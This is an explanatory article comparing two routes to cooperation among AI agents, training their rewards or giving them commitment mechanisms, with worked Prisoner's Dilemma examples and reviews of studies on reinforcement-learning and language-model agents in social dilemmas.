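# Training AI agents to cooperate, or giving them communication and commitment: which produces better cooperation

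## The two approaches and how their results are measured

Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that studies how agents, whether machines or the people they act for, can reach arrangements that leave all of them better off. Its difficult cases are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, suppose a self-driving car, A, needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic, and another, B, will make room as long as A keeps moving and doesn't stay in B's lane. Both do better if the crossing goes smoothly, but A may have an incentive to stay once B has let it in.

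Designers can get AI agents to cooperate in two ways. The first is to change the agents through training, either by rewarding them for the group's result as well as their own or by training them until they return favours and punish cheating. The second is to leave the agents' goals alone and change what they can say and promise, by giving them a message channel, an enforceable contract, or a third party that acts for whoever signs up.

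The second approach reflects a deliberate choice of scope in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the field. The paper lists four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. It takes the agents' fundamental preferences as given and leaves shaping them mostly to alignment research, which aims to make an AI system want what its owner intends. Neither field fully covers training an agent to care about a stranger's payoff, because its owner may not want that. For example, the owner of car B may not want a car that is generous to car A.

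Which approach a designer can use depends a good deal on who the designer is. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual, who can improve one agent, from that of a planner, who can change the rules for a whole population. A carmaker, for example, can change only its own cars, while a road authority can change the rules for all of them. In *CoopEval*, a benchmark for language-model agents, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that training for kindness works only if every user or model provider chooses to do it. But changing the rules requires somebody to enforce the contract or run the third party, and the same researchers concede that some goods can't be handed over as payment.

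### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives

The running example is a small game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues use. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2.

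If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns Row exactly 1 more whatever Column does, so game theorists call it strictly dominant. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when both could have gotten 2 by cooperating. Recent language models mostly defect when they play such games once, and reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward) also tend to end up defecting if each pursues only its own reward.

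This argument fails at a different point under each approach. For an agent that values the sum of both payoffs, cooperating yields 4 and defecting yields 3 if its partner cooperates, and cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 2 if its partner defects, so cooperation is its dominant strategy. A commitment leaves the agents' values unchanged. If Row can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so even a perfectly selfish Column cooperates.

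The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the social dilemmas, games in which individually rational choices leave everyone worse off than mutual cooperation would. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard test for two-player games. Mutual cooperation must yield a higher payoff than mutual defection, than cooperating alone, and than the average of exploiting and being exploited. At least one of two temptations, greed or fear, must also be present, and the running example has both. Greed means exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it (here 3 against 2). Fear means defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with it (1 against 0).

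In the Stag Hunt, the only obstacle to cooperation is fear that the partner won't cooperate, since nobody gains by betraying a partner who hunts stag. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues give, two hunters who both hunt stag get 1 each, a hunter who hunts hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets −1.2. Hunting stag is therefore worth the risk if the chance that the partner does the same is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55 per cent. A believable "I'm going for the stag" can be enough to solve this coordination problem, because a hunter who expects to be believed does best by following through. Such an announcement does much less in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who expects cooperation still earns more by defecting. A study that shows messages working should therefore be interpreted according to which of the two games its agents were actually playing.

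In a public goods game, each member of a group can gain by free-riding on the others. In the three-player version in *CoopEval*, each player holds one unit and may put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half and is split evenly among all three players, whether or not they contributed, so a contributed unit returns only 0.5 to the player who gave it and 0.5 to each of the others. If everybody contributes, all get 1.5; if nobody does, all keep 1; a lone free-rider gets 2 while the two contributors get 1 each. Cooperation is harder to sustain here than in a two-player game, where a player who stops cooperating in response to a cheat hurts only the cheat. In a larger group, withdrawing a contribution also hurts the players who cooperated. With three players, it takes 0.5 from the free-rider and 0.5 from the other contributor.

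Most of the reinforcement-learning experiments use dilemmas that play out over time as agents move around a grid. Two games appear especially often, Cleanup and Commons Harvest (usually just called Harvest). Cleanup is a public goods game in which agents earn reward by picking apples in an orchard fed by a river. Pollution keeps flowing into the river, and the apples grow more slowly as it builds up, until they stop growing altogether. Some agents have to leave the orchard to clean the river, but each earns more if others do the cleaning. Harvest has no river. Its apples regrow faster near other apples and never regrow in a patch that agents have stripped bare. Each agent has an incentive to take the last apples before a neighbour does.

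To check that such an environment is a dilemma, researchers sort whole policies (rules that turn what an agent observes into what it does) into cooperative and defecting ones, run them against each other in simulation, and see whether the long-run rewards satisfy the same inequalities. The extra realism makes results harder to interpret. Du and colleagues point out that agents in these environments have to learn how to carry out a choice as well as which choice to make, so a poor harvest may come from selfishness or from agents that never learned how to clean a river.

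### Equilibrium, and why repetition counts as a mechanism

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, mutual defection. The Stag Hunt has one where both players hunt stag and a worse one where both hunt hare, so the hunters can get stuck hunting hare.

In games with several stages, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would have no reason to carry out. Suppose that after the Prisoner's Dilemma each player may pay 1 to fine the other 2, and that both plan to cooperate and to fine a defector. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who defected would end up with 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 2. But once a player has defected, the victim would lose 1 by imposing the fine and gain nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies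 to form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play would never reach if everyone followed the plan. Under this requirement, neither player in the example would ever pay for a fine, so both defect.

Repetition can support cooperation. Suppose that after each round the two players meet again with probability 0.8, and that both follow a strategy called grim trigger. Each player cooperates until someone defects, then defects in every later round. Cooperating throughout earns a player 2 a round over an expected five rounds, for a total of 10. Defecting at once earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the four further rounds expected, for a total of 7. The threat to keep defecting is credible because once both players are defecting, neither can gain by going back to cooperation alone. With these payoffs, grim trigger sustains cooperation whenever the chance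 of another round is at least one half. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Reputation works similarly for players who keep changing partners. Players can look up how a new partner has behaved before, so a player who cheats one partner may be treated worse by the next. Tewolde and colleagues count both repetition and reputation as cooperation mechanisms, along with contracts and mediators. All four change the rules, the information or the available agreements so that cooperation can benefit the agents, without changing the agents' values.

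The two approaches overlap. An agent can be trained to reciprocate, but trained reciprocity also depends on a mechanism, either another round or a record that the next partner can read. In a single anonymous game, the agent has nothing to reciprocate, whereas an agent that values its partner's payoff will still cooperate. Published categories also mix the two approaches. Du and colleagues group "gifting", in which agents can give each other reward, with methods that make agents care about others, though a selfish agent can use a gift as a bribe. In any direct comparison, it matters whether the agents on both sides could play repeatedly and remember what had happened.

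### Four measures of cooperation

Whatever the designer changes, the score should come from the payoffs of the original game. Otherwise an agent trained on the group's total looks richer because its training reward includes other agents' payoffs. Mechanisms need a similar restriction. *CoopEval* requires that they create no payoff that wasn't in the original game and that they leave players free to act as they could before. Under this rule, a contract can move money between players but can't add a subsidy from outside.

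Group payoff is the measure that nearly everybody reports, either as a sum or as an average per agent. To compare different games, researchers can rescale it so that universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1. In formula,

normalised welfare = (average payoff − average under universal defection) / (average under universal cooperation − average under universal defection).

In the running example, this score is the average payoff minus 1. It doesn't show how the payoff was divided between the players. A pair in which one player always exploits the other averages 1.5 and scores 0.5, the same as a pair that cooperates in half its rounds and defects together in the rest. Some studies of Cleanup and Harvest add a measure of equality for this reason, but Du and colleagues found little agreement on any measure of cooperativeness beyond the collective total.

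Group payoff also doesn't show an agent's exploitability, which is how much it loses when its partner tries to take advantage of it. Suppose two agents each play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner. One always cooperates, and the other plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Each earns 20 when paired with a copy of itself, a normalised welfare of 1, so testing them only against their own copies would not distinguish them. Against an agent that always defects, the unconditional cooperator earns 0, while tit-for-tat earns 9 because it is exploited only in the first round. Constant defection would have guaranteed at least 10, so the unconditional cooperator loses 10 and tit-for-tat loses 1.

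Measured exploitability depends on how hard the tester looks for weaknesses. One can calculate that no partner can push tit-for-tat's score below 9 over ten rounds, but nobody can do the same for a neural network, and a crude test opponent may miss weaknesses that one trained to find them would expose. Exploitability alone is also not enough to judge an agent, because an agent that always defects has none but never achieves any cooperation.

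Stability under further optimisation concerns what happens after the designer has finished, when agents may go on learning and users may replace an agent that earns less with one that earns more. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this replacement with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology. They start with equal shares of each agent, let the shares of agents that earn more grow step by step, and after 1,000 steps record what each agent earns in the resulting population. In the one-shot game, if a fraction *p* of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 2*p* on average and a defector earns 1 + 2*p*, so defectors always earn 1 more and take over. If the game lasts ten rounds and the population is split between tit-for-tat and constant defection, tit-for-tat earns 9 + 11*p* on average and constant defection earns 10 + 2*p*, where *p* is now tit-for-tat's share, so tit-for-tat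 grows whenever it makes up more than a ninth of the population.

Replicator dynamics, however, can only change the proportions of agents already in the pool, whereas further training might produce agents that are better at cheating. Cooperation that survives this kind of selection is therefore a weaker result than cooperation that survives continued learning by opponents. "Robust" cooperation can refer to either result, depending on the study.

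Finally, cross-play pairs agents that were trained separately, whereas self-play pairs an agent with copies of itself. An agent can be hard to exploit and do well with its copies, but still do badly with agents trained separately. Suppose two groups of agents use the first two rounds to recognize their own members. Members of one group defect and then cooperate, while members of the other cooperate and then defect. An agent that sees its own group's sequence cooperates from then on, and otherwise it defects. Over ten rounds, two members of the same group earn 19 each. Members of different groups earn 11 each, barely more than if they had defected from the start, even though each would have cooperated with a member of its own group.

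Tewolde and colleagues pair each of their six language models with every other and average the payoffs. This is a reasonable first measure, but an agent can also raise its average by exploiting the weaker models in the pool. Results also depend on who is in the majority. Du and colleagues distinguish between an agent that must learn the habits of an unfamiliar group it visits and a resident population that must maintain its public goods as strangers arrive. The tit-for-tat calculations above show how much the results can differ between these situations. A lone tit-for-tat player among nine or more constant defectors does no better than they do, while a lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns 12 to their 20.

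## Training agents to value the group's payoff

The most direct way to make an agent cooperate is to change the reward it learns from to include its neighbours' payoffs as well as its own. Designers then don't have to work out in advance what cooperation will look like in a given game.

### Three ways to rewrite the reward

Write r_i for what agent i earns in the original game. The simplest version of group-reward training gives every agent the total for all N players:

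U_i = r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_N

A milder version counts an agent's own payoff in full and everybody else's at a weight w:

U_i = r_i + w × (sum of the other agents' payoffs)

With w = 0 the agent is selfish, and with w = 1 this is the summed reward again.

Inequity aversion gives the agent no stake in how well others do, only a penalty for any gap between their payoffs and its own. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the formula in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games:

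U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead of i) − β/(N − 1) × (sum of the amounts by which i is ahead of others)

Here α measures something like envy and β something like guilt. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's reward becomes:

| Row's training reward | Column cooperates: Row cooperates / defects | Column defects: Row cooperates / defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 2 / 3 | 0 / 1 |
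| Summed payoff | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Own payoff plus w × Column's | 2 + 2w / 3 | 3w / 1 + w |
| Inequity aversion | 2 / 3 − 3β | −3α / 1 |

With the weighted reward, cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting if 2 + 2w > 3, and cooperating with a defector is better if 3w > 1 + w. Both conditions reduce to w > 1/2. An agent therefore cooperates, whatever it expects its partner to do, if it counts the partner's payoff at more than half its own, and defects as a selfish agent would if it counts it at less than half. The threshold is one half because cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 1 and raises Column's by 2.

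Other payoffs can produce two thresholds. For example, a Prisoner's Dilemma might give 7 for exploiting a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. An agent then does better by cooperating with a cooperator when the weight w is above 0.4, but with a defector only when w is above 0.75. Between those values it does best by matching its partner, which makes the game a kind of Stag Hunt. The weight needed to secure cooperation can therefore differ between games.

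The new reward also doesn't change the partner. An agent with w above 1/2 that meets a selfish partner cooperates and earns 0, while the partner earns 3. The agent's training reward is 3w, which is more than the 1 + w it would have gotten by defecting, so further training on the same reward does not push it toward defecting.

An inequity-averse agent with β above 1/3 does better by cooperating with a cooperator than by exploiting it. Against a defector, cooperating earns it nothing and incurs a penalty of 3α, so it defects. These preferences also turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which mutual defection remains an equilibrium. With β = 1/2 and no envy, for example, the agent cooperates only if it puts the chance of the partner cooperating above two thirds. It is harder to exploit than an agent trained on the summed reward, but it can get stuck in mutual defection.

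### Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested the Fehr–Schmidt formula on groups of five reinforcement-learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent learned separately and saw only a 15-by-15 window of the grid. An apple gave a reward of 1, and agents could fire a beam that took 1 from their own reward and 50 from their target's. Every episode of Cleanup began with so much waste in the water that no apples could grow until an agent did some cleaning.

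Agents on a grid rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so comparing payoffs step by step makes little sense. The researchers had each agent compare running totals in which older apples count for less. This makes the total penalty much larger, because an agent that goes one apple ahead is penalised at every later step until the gap fades. If the gap shrinks by 5 per cent a step and nobody catches up, the penalties add up to 20 times the first one. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, although a β that small would change nothing in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma above.

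In Cleanup, selfish agents did badly, but in groups of five guilty agents, two did most of the cleaning and the group's total harvest was large. Envy didn't help there, because fining free-riders doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, making all five agents guilty helped a little, but making just one of them envious helped much more. The envious agent fined neighbours that overharvested, and they learned to hold back. With α = 5 and four neighbours, each apple of one neighbour's lead lowers the envious agent's reward by 1.25 per step, so the agent can soon gain by giving up 1 unit of reward to wipe out a big lead.

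Hughes and colleagues also delayed the guilt and envy signals, and the benefit disappeared. They take this as evidence that inequity aversion helps partly by giving early warning. A stripped orchard eventually hurts everyone, but a learning algorithm has trouble connecting that damage to an apple picked hundreds of steps earlier, and it learns more easily from an immediate penalty.

The drawbacks were considerable. In Harvest, the group saved its apples but lost a great deal of reward to fines. In Cleanup, guilt worked only when most agents in the group had it. Guilty agents are penalized for being ahead, which leaves them with no defence against neighbours that aren't, and Hughes and colleagues concede that they are "quite exploitable".

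Hughes and colleagues deliberately left summed reward out of their comparison, so their results can't show whether it works better. They gave three reasons for avoiding it. An agent rewarded for everyone's apples gets credit for harvests it had nothing to do with, and it becomes harder to tell which of its own actions helped as the number of agents grows. A designer may have no access to everyone's rewards, for privacy or other reasons. And agents trained together on a joint reward adapt to the particular partners they trained with. Researchers have since measured how far selfish partners can exploit agents trained on summed reward, and have compared joint training with contracts. Others have applied explicit social rewards to language models.

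### Fine-tuning language models on moral rewards

Developers often shape a language model's values by training it on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, which leaves the values implicit. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, wrote the values as formulas instead. They had Gemma2-2b, a small open model from Google, play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and trained it by reinforcement learning, using a reward computed from the moves.

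Their utilitarian reward is the summed payoff from the table above. Their deontological reward penalises the model for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. The two rewards can favour different actions against a persistent defector. In the running game, cooperating with one still increases the summed payoff, but the deontological reward does not penalise defecting, so a model that follows the deontological rule can still protect itself.

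Tennant and colleagues also used moral rewards to train a selfish strategy out of a model that had already learned it. This could help developers correct a selfish agent, but it also means that further training can overwrite a disposition. Nothing about the method rules out training a cooperative agent to be selfish in the same way.

They then tried the fine-tuned models on four other two-player games, and only some of the learned strategies carried over. This kind of test matters because a model that learns to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have learned only to pick the move that earned reward in training, not to value the group's total payoff. In a game where both players do better by making the opposite move, a model that valued the total would switch instead of repeating the move it was trained on.

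A later study, *Pedagogical Games* (2026), fine-tuned language models on purely numerical games with moral rewards and no moral language, then tested them in interactive environments unrelated to the games. Harmful actions fell by 35 per cent in the best case. The effect appeared only when the models trained on repeated public goods games whose complexity suited their ability, and not when they trained on two-player reciprocity games. If this result holds up, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may be a poor way to teach a general concern for others, even if it teaches cooperation within the game itself. A reduction in harmful actions also doesn't necessarily mean that the models cooperate more.

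A developer can skip the reinforcement learning by working out what an agent with the desired values would choose and training the model to copy those choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes this method for GPT-4o. One version learned from the choices of a purely selfish player, and the other from those of *homo moralis*, a figure from behavioural economics who gives some weight, κ, to the payoff that would result if the partner acted the same way. In the running game, *homo moralis* gets 2 from cooperating with a cooperator and 3 − 2κ from defecting. With a defector, it gets 2κ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperation again becomes dominant at κ = 1/2. The method needs only a small dataset. However, the researchers computed every choice from one fixed set of beliefs about how partners behave, so the training may not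 prepare a model for partners who behave differently.

### Asking a model to be cooperative

Prompting takes even less compute, since it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) gave three versions of GPT-3.5 personas and had them play six rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the 7, 5, 3 and 0 payoffs described above. The fifteen personas fell into five groups, including altruistic ones, such as a selfless philanthropist, and competitive ones, such as a ruthless equities trader. The researchers combined the personas with random changes of wording and format to create 450 simulated participants. Each played against four scripted partners: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and two tit-for-tat players, one of which opened with a defection. The models also played a one-shot Dictator Game, in which one player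 alone decides how to divide a sum of money.

| Persona | Cooperation, repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation, Dictator Game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The personas changed behaviour in the expected direction, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the altruists cooperated only 11 percentage points more often than the control group, which had a neutral persona or none. One reason may be that every participant had game instructions to earn as much money as possible, which conflicted with the altruistic personas.

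The averages don't show that some personas were easier to exploit than others. Cooperative personas cooperated more with a tit-for-tat partner that opened with cooperation than with one that opened with defection, although they were more forgiving of constant defectors than Phelps and Russell had predicted. Altruistic personas in the newest of the three versions came closest to real altruism but were also the easiest to exploit, because they cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time with every partner, including the one that always defected. At 75 per cent, a player facing that partner would expect to earn 4.5 over six rounds, compared with 18 for defecting throughout, and the partner would earn 36.

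GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but researchers still use prompts of this kind. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), newer models such as GPT-5.4-Mini played Centipede Games, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a pot. Without a statement about how much to value the other player's payoff, choices varied more between models than between versions of the game or the prompt, so a designer who relies on prompting starts with different default behaviour in each model.

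### Whether the disposition survives more reasoning

Many language models cooperate without any special training or persona, presumably as a by-product of their training to be helpful. This disposition is only useful if it lasts when the model thinks harder about its situation. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this with a one-shot public goods game for four players. The pot doubles before the players split it equally, so players get back half a unit for each unit they contribute.

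GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 per cent of trials when the researchers had it break the decision into 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and decide again cut cooperation by about 58 per cent. The model wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", a goal nobody had given it. Some of the drop may therefore come from how the model framed the problem rather than from the reasoning that followed.

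Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They ran 100 trials for each model in each game.

| Ordinary model → reasoning counterpart | Cooperation, Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation, public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
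| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated to begin with. GPT-4o and o1 were trained separately and differ in more than how long they reason. Extended thinking, by contrast, is a feature of Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself, and turning it on reduced cooperation by only a few percentage points. So reasoning alone does not make every model selfish, and what developers train into a model before it starts reasoning seems to matter a great deal.

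This evidence is also hard to interpret because the games are one-shot. Defecting in a one-shot game is the right answer for a player that cares only about its own payoff, and a model that finds the right answer more often is simply reasoning better. Reasoning has more scope to favour cooperation in a longer game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, and got 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The pot grew by 60 per cent before the group's members split it. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed and nobody was punished, and 40 if everyone free-rode. The table adds normalised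 welfare, calculated from those two figures and the reported average payoffs.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share contributing 5 or less | Normalised welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.67 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | −0.01 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.29 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.31 |
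| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.12 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | −0.25 |

Every ordinary model contributed more on average than any reasoning model in the lower half. Agents whose cooperation collapsed over the game cited self-interested equilibrium play and free-riding in their written explanations far more often than agents that kept cooperating. Changing the game's parameters and presenting it as a story largely preserved the contrast between Llama and o1-mini.

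The o3-mini results complicate the conclusion because they compare the same model at different effort settings. With more effort, the agents contributed more but had lower welfare, at least partly because they punished each other more. At high effort, their contributions would have been worth about 47.5 tokens a round to each agent, but each ended up with 37. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each of o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview, against five of the other models, so those two results are weak evidence. Even so, the o3-mini agents hardly fit the idea that models reason their way to free-riding.

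The setting also made reciprocity hard. The researchers shuffled the agents' identities every round and allowed no messages, so an agent could not track a free-rider from one round to the next.

Both teams tested models from 2024 and early 2025. The finding by Tewolde and colleagues that recent models mostly defect in one-shot games is consistent with their results, though it does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Telling a model that a choice is a moral one does not reliably make it cooperate either. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), language models played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games in explicitly moral settings, and often stopped acting morally when it lowered their own payoff. But all of these studies tested models' existing dispositions. Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the group's payoff and then gave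 it more time to reason. A model that really valued the group's total payoff would have no reason to free-ride, however long it reasoned, because contributing maximises that total in these games.

Even a durable disposition to cooperate has to hold up among less cooperative agents. Li and Shirado placed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mix. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 became somewhat more cooperative, but GPT-4o's cooperation declined by more. In groups with two of each, overall cooperation fell from about 58 per cent to below 50. Within the mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. A user choosing between the two models for such a group would therefore have picked o1, but if every user did the same, their group would contain only o1 and earn 740 points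 on average.

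## Training agents to reward cooperation and punish defection

An agent that values the group's payoff keeps cooperating even when a selfish partner exploits it. A designer can avoid this by leaving the agent selfish and training it to cooperate only with partners that cooperate in return. Such an agent cooperates because it would lose more in later rounds by defecting than it would gain immediately.

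### When conditional cooperation is stable

The threshold of one half for grim trigger in the running Prisoner's Dilemma comes from comparing what cooperation and defection earn for any chance γ of another round. Players can expect 1/(1 − γ) rounds in all, so cooperating throughout earns at least as much as defecting at once if

2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2γ, so γ must be at least 1/2. A player that defects gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. At γ = 1/2 there is one later round on average, so the gain equals the expected loss. For other payoffs, the threshold is the immediate gain from defecting divided by the sum of that gain and the loss per later round.

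The uncertain ending matters because if both players know which round is the last, both defect in it, since nobody can punish them afterward. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Grim trigger also never forgives, so one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat recovers more easily and deters defection at the same threshold, but its threat to retaliate is not fully credible. Suppose Row defects once by mistake and both players then follow tit-for-tat. They take turns exploiting each other, and with γ = 0.8 Column can expect a total of about 8.3 from the next round on, compared with 10 if it overlooks the mistake. A player that calculates this would forgive, which gives Row a reason to defect again. A neural network that has learned to retaliate doesn't redo this calculation during a game, so it carries out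 the threat, at least until someone trains it further.

### Why selfish learners defect anyway

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and selfish learners usually end up there even when γ is well above 1/2. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls an agent a "naive learner" if it treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. After each batch of games, a naive learner changes its policy in the direction that would raise its own reward against the partner's current policy.

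Suppose Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Row then earns an average of 1 + 2q − p per round. Row earns more by lowering p, whatever the value of q, and Column likewise earns more by lowering q, so both learn to defect.

This changes if Column responds to what Row does. Let r be the amount by which Row's cooperation raises the chance that Column cooperates in the next round. Cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2r in the next round, if there is one, so Row gains from cooperating only if 2γr > 1. With γ = 0.8, r has to be above 0.625. If Column plays tit-for-tat, r is 1, but a new agent with a random policy barely responds to its partner. Both agents therefore learn to defect before either has a reason to reciprocate, and once both always defect, r is zero and neither has an incentive to cooperate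 again.

Foerster and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of naive learners over 50 training runs. Their agents discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.96 per round, which is equivalent here to a 0.96 chance of another round. Each payoff was 3 lower than in the running example. With 3 added back, the naive learners averaged 1.02 a round, almost exactly what two constant defectors earn.

### Opponent shaping

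The alternative that Foerster and colleagues proposed, LOLA, started a line of research called opponent shaping. A LOLA agent takes account of how its own policy affects what its partner will learn. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for the total reward each can expect. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to increase

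V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step that the partner would take next if it were a naive learner trying to increase V₂. The size and direction of that step depend on θ₁, so the agent can influence it. If the agent cooperates more often after its partner cooperates than after it defects, the partner's next step will be towards cooperation. In practice, LOLA adds a term to the ordinary update that multiplies two quantities: how much the agent would benefit from a change in its partner's policy, and how much the agent's own policy affects the direction in which the partner learns.

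Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged 1.94 a round. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent earned 1.72 against a naive learner's 1.46, two LOLA agents earned 1.96 each, and two naive learners earned 1.01 each. An agent therefore earned more by using LOLA, whichever of the two methods its partner used. But these opponents all improved by small steps from wherever they started. Foerster and colleagues did not test LOLA against opponents that search more widely for its weaknesses, which they left to later work.

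In its basic form, LOLA also requires the agent to know its partner's parameters and payoffs. Foerster and colleagues had agents estimate the parameters from their partner's behaviour in the Coin Game, a grid world where agents pick up coloured coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Agents with full access to the parameters picked up their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for agents that had to estimate them.

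Later methods addressed other weaknesses. *COLA* (2022) tackled the problem that when two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly treats the other as naive. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) made the outcome depend less on how a network encodes its policy. *LOQA* (2024) dropped the imagined learning step. It assumes that the partner tends to choose the actions it expects to bring it the most reward, and it changes the agent's behaviour so that the actions that most reward the partner also help the agent.

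### The Advantage Alignment update

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a small change in a standard learning rule. The rule depends on an action's advantage, which is how much better off an agent is after the action than it would be on average in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage to the agent, A¹, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that advantage in round t with

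A¹ₜ + β × γ × (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + ...) × A²ₜ

The first term is the agent's own advantage, so the agent remains selfish. The sum in brackets adds up the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting for more. The sum is positive if the agent has done better than expected and negative if it has done worse. A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the current round, and β sets the weight of the added term.

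If the agent has recently gained, the added term makes actions that help the partner more likely and actions that hurt it less likely. If the agent has recently lost, the effect reverses. This works because the agent's past gains depend partly on the partner's choices. When the agent responds to a helpful choice by treating the partner well, that choice earns the partner more reward, so a partner that is learning to maximise its own reward will make it more often.

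In the running game, suppose both players have so far chosen at random and earned an average of 1.5 a round. Suppose also that only the payoffs from the current and previous rounds count, with γ = 0.9 and β = 2. Cooperating now earns the agent 0.5 less than its average and its partner 1 more. The total push towards cooperating is therefore −0.5 + 2 × 0.81 × the agent's advantage in the last round.

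| Last round | Agent's advantage in that round | Push towards cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +0.5 | +0.31 |
| Agent exploited its partner | +1.5 | +1.93 |
| Partner exploited the agent | −1.5 | −2.93 |
| Both defected | −0.5 | −1.31 |

The push is positive when the partner cooperated and negative when it defected, so the agent moves towards tit-for-tat. If β were below about 1.2, the push in the first row would also be negative, and the agent would learn to defect after mutual cooperation.

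The networks that Duque and colleagues trained on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned something close to tit-for-tat. The researchers then tried a negotiation game in which two agents divide items they value differently. Selfishly trained agents demanded everything. Agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards did well with each other but never retaliated when selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with their own copies and resisted exploitation by agents that always defected.

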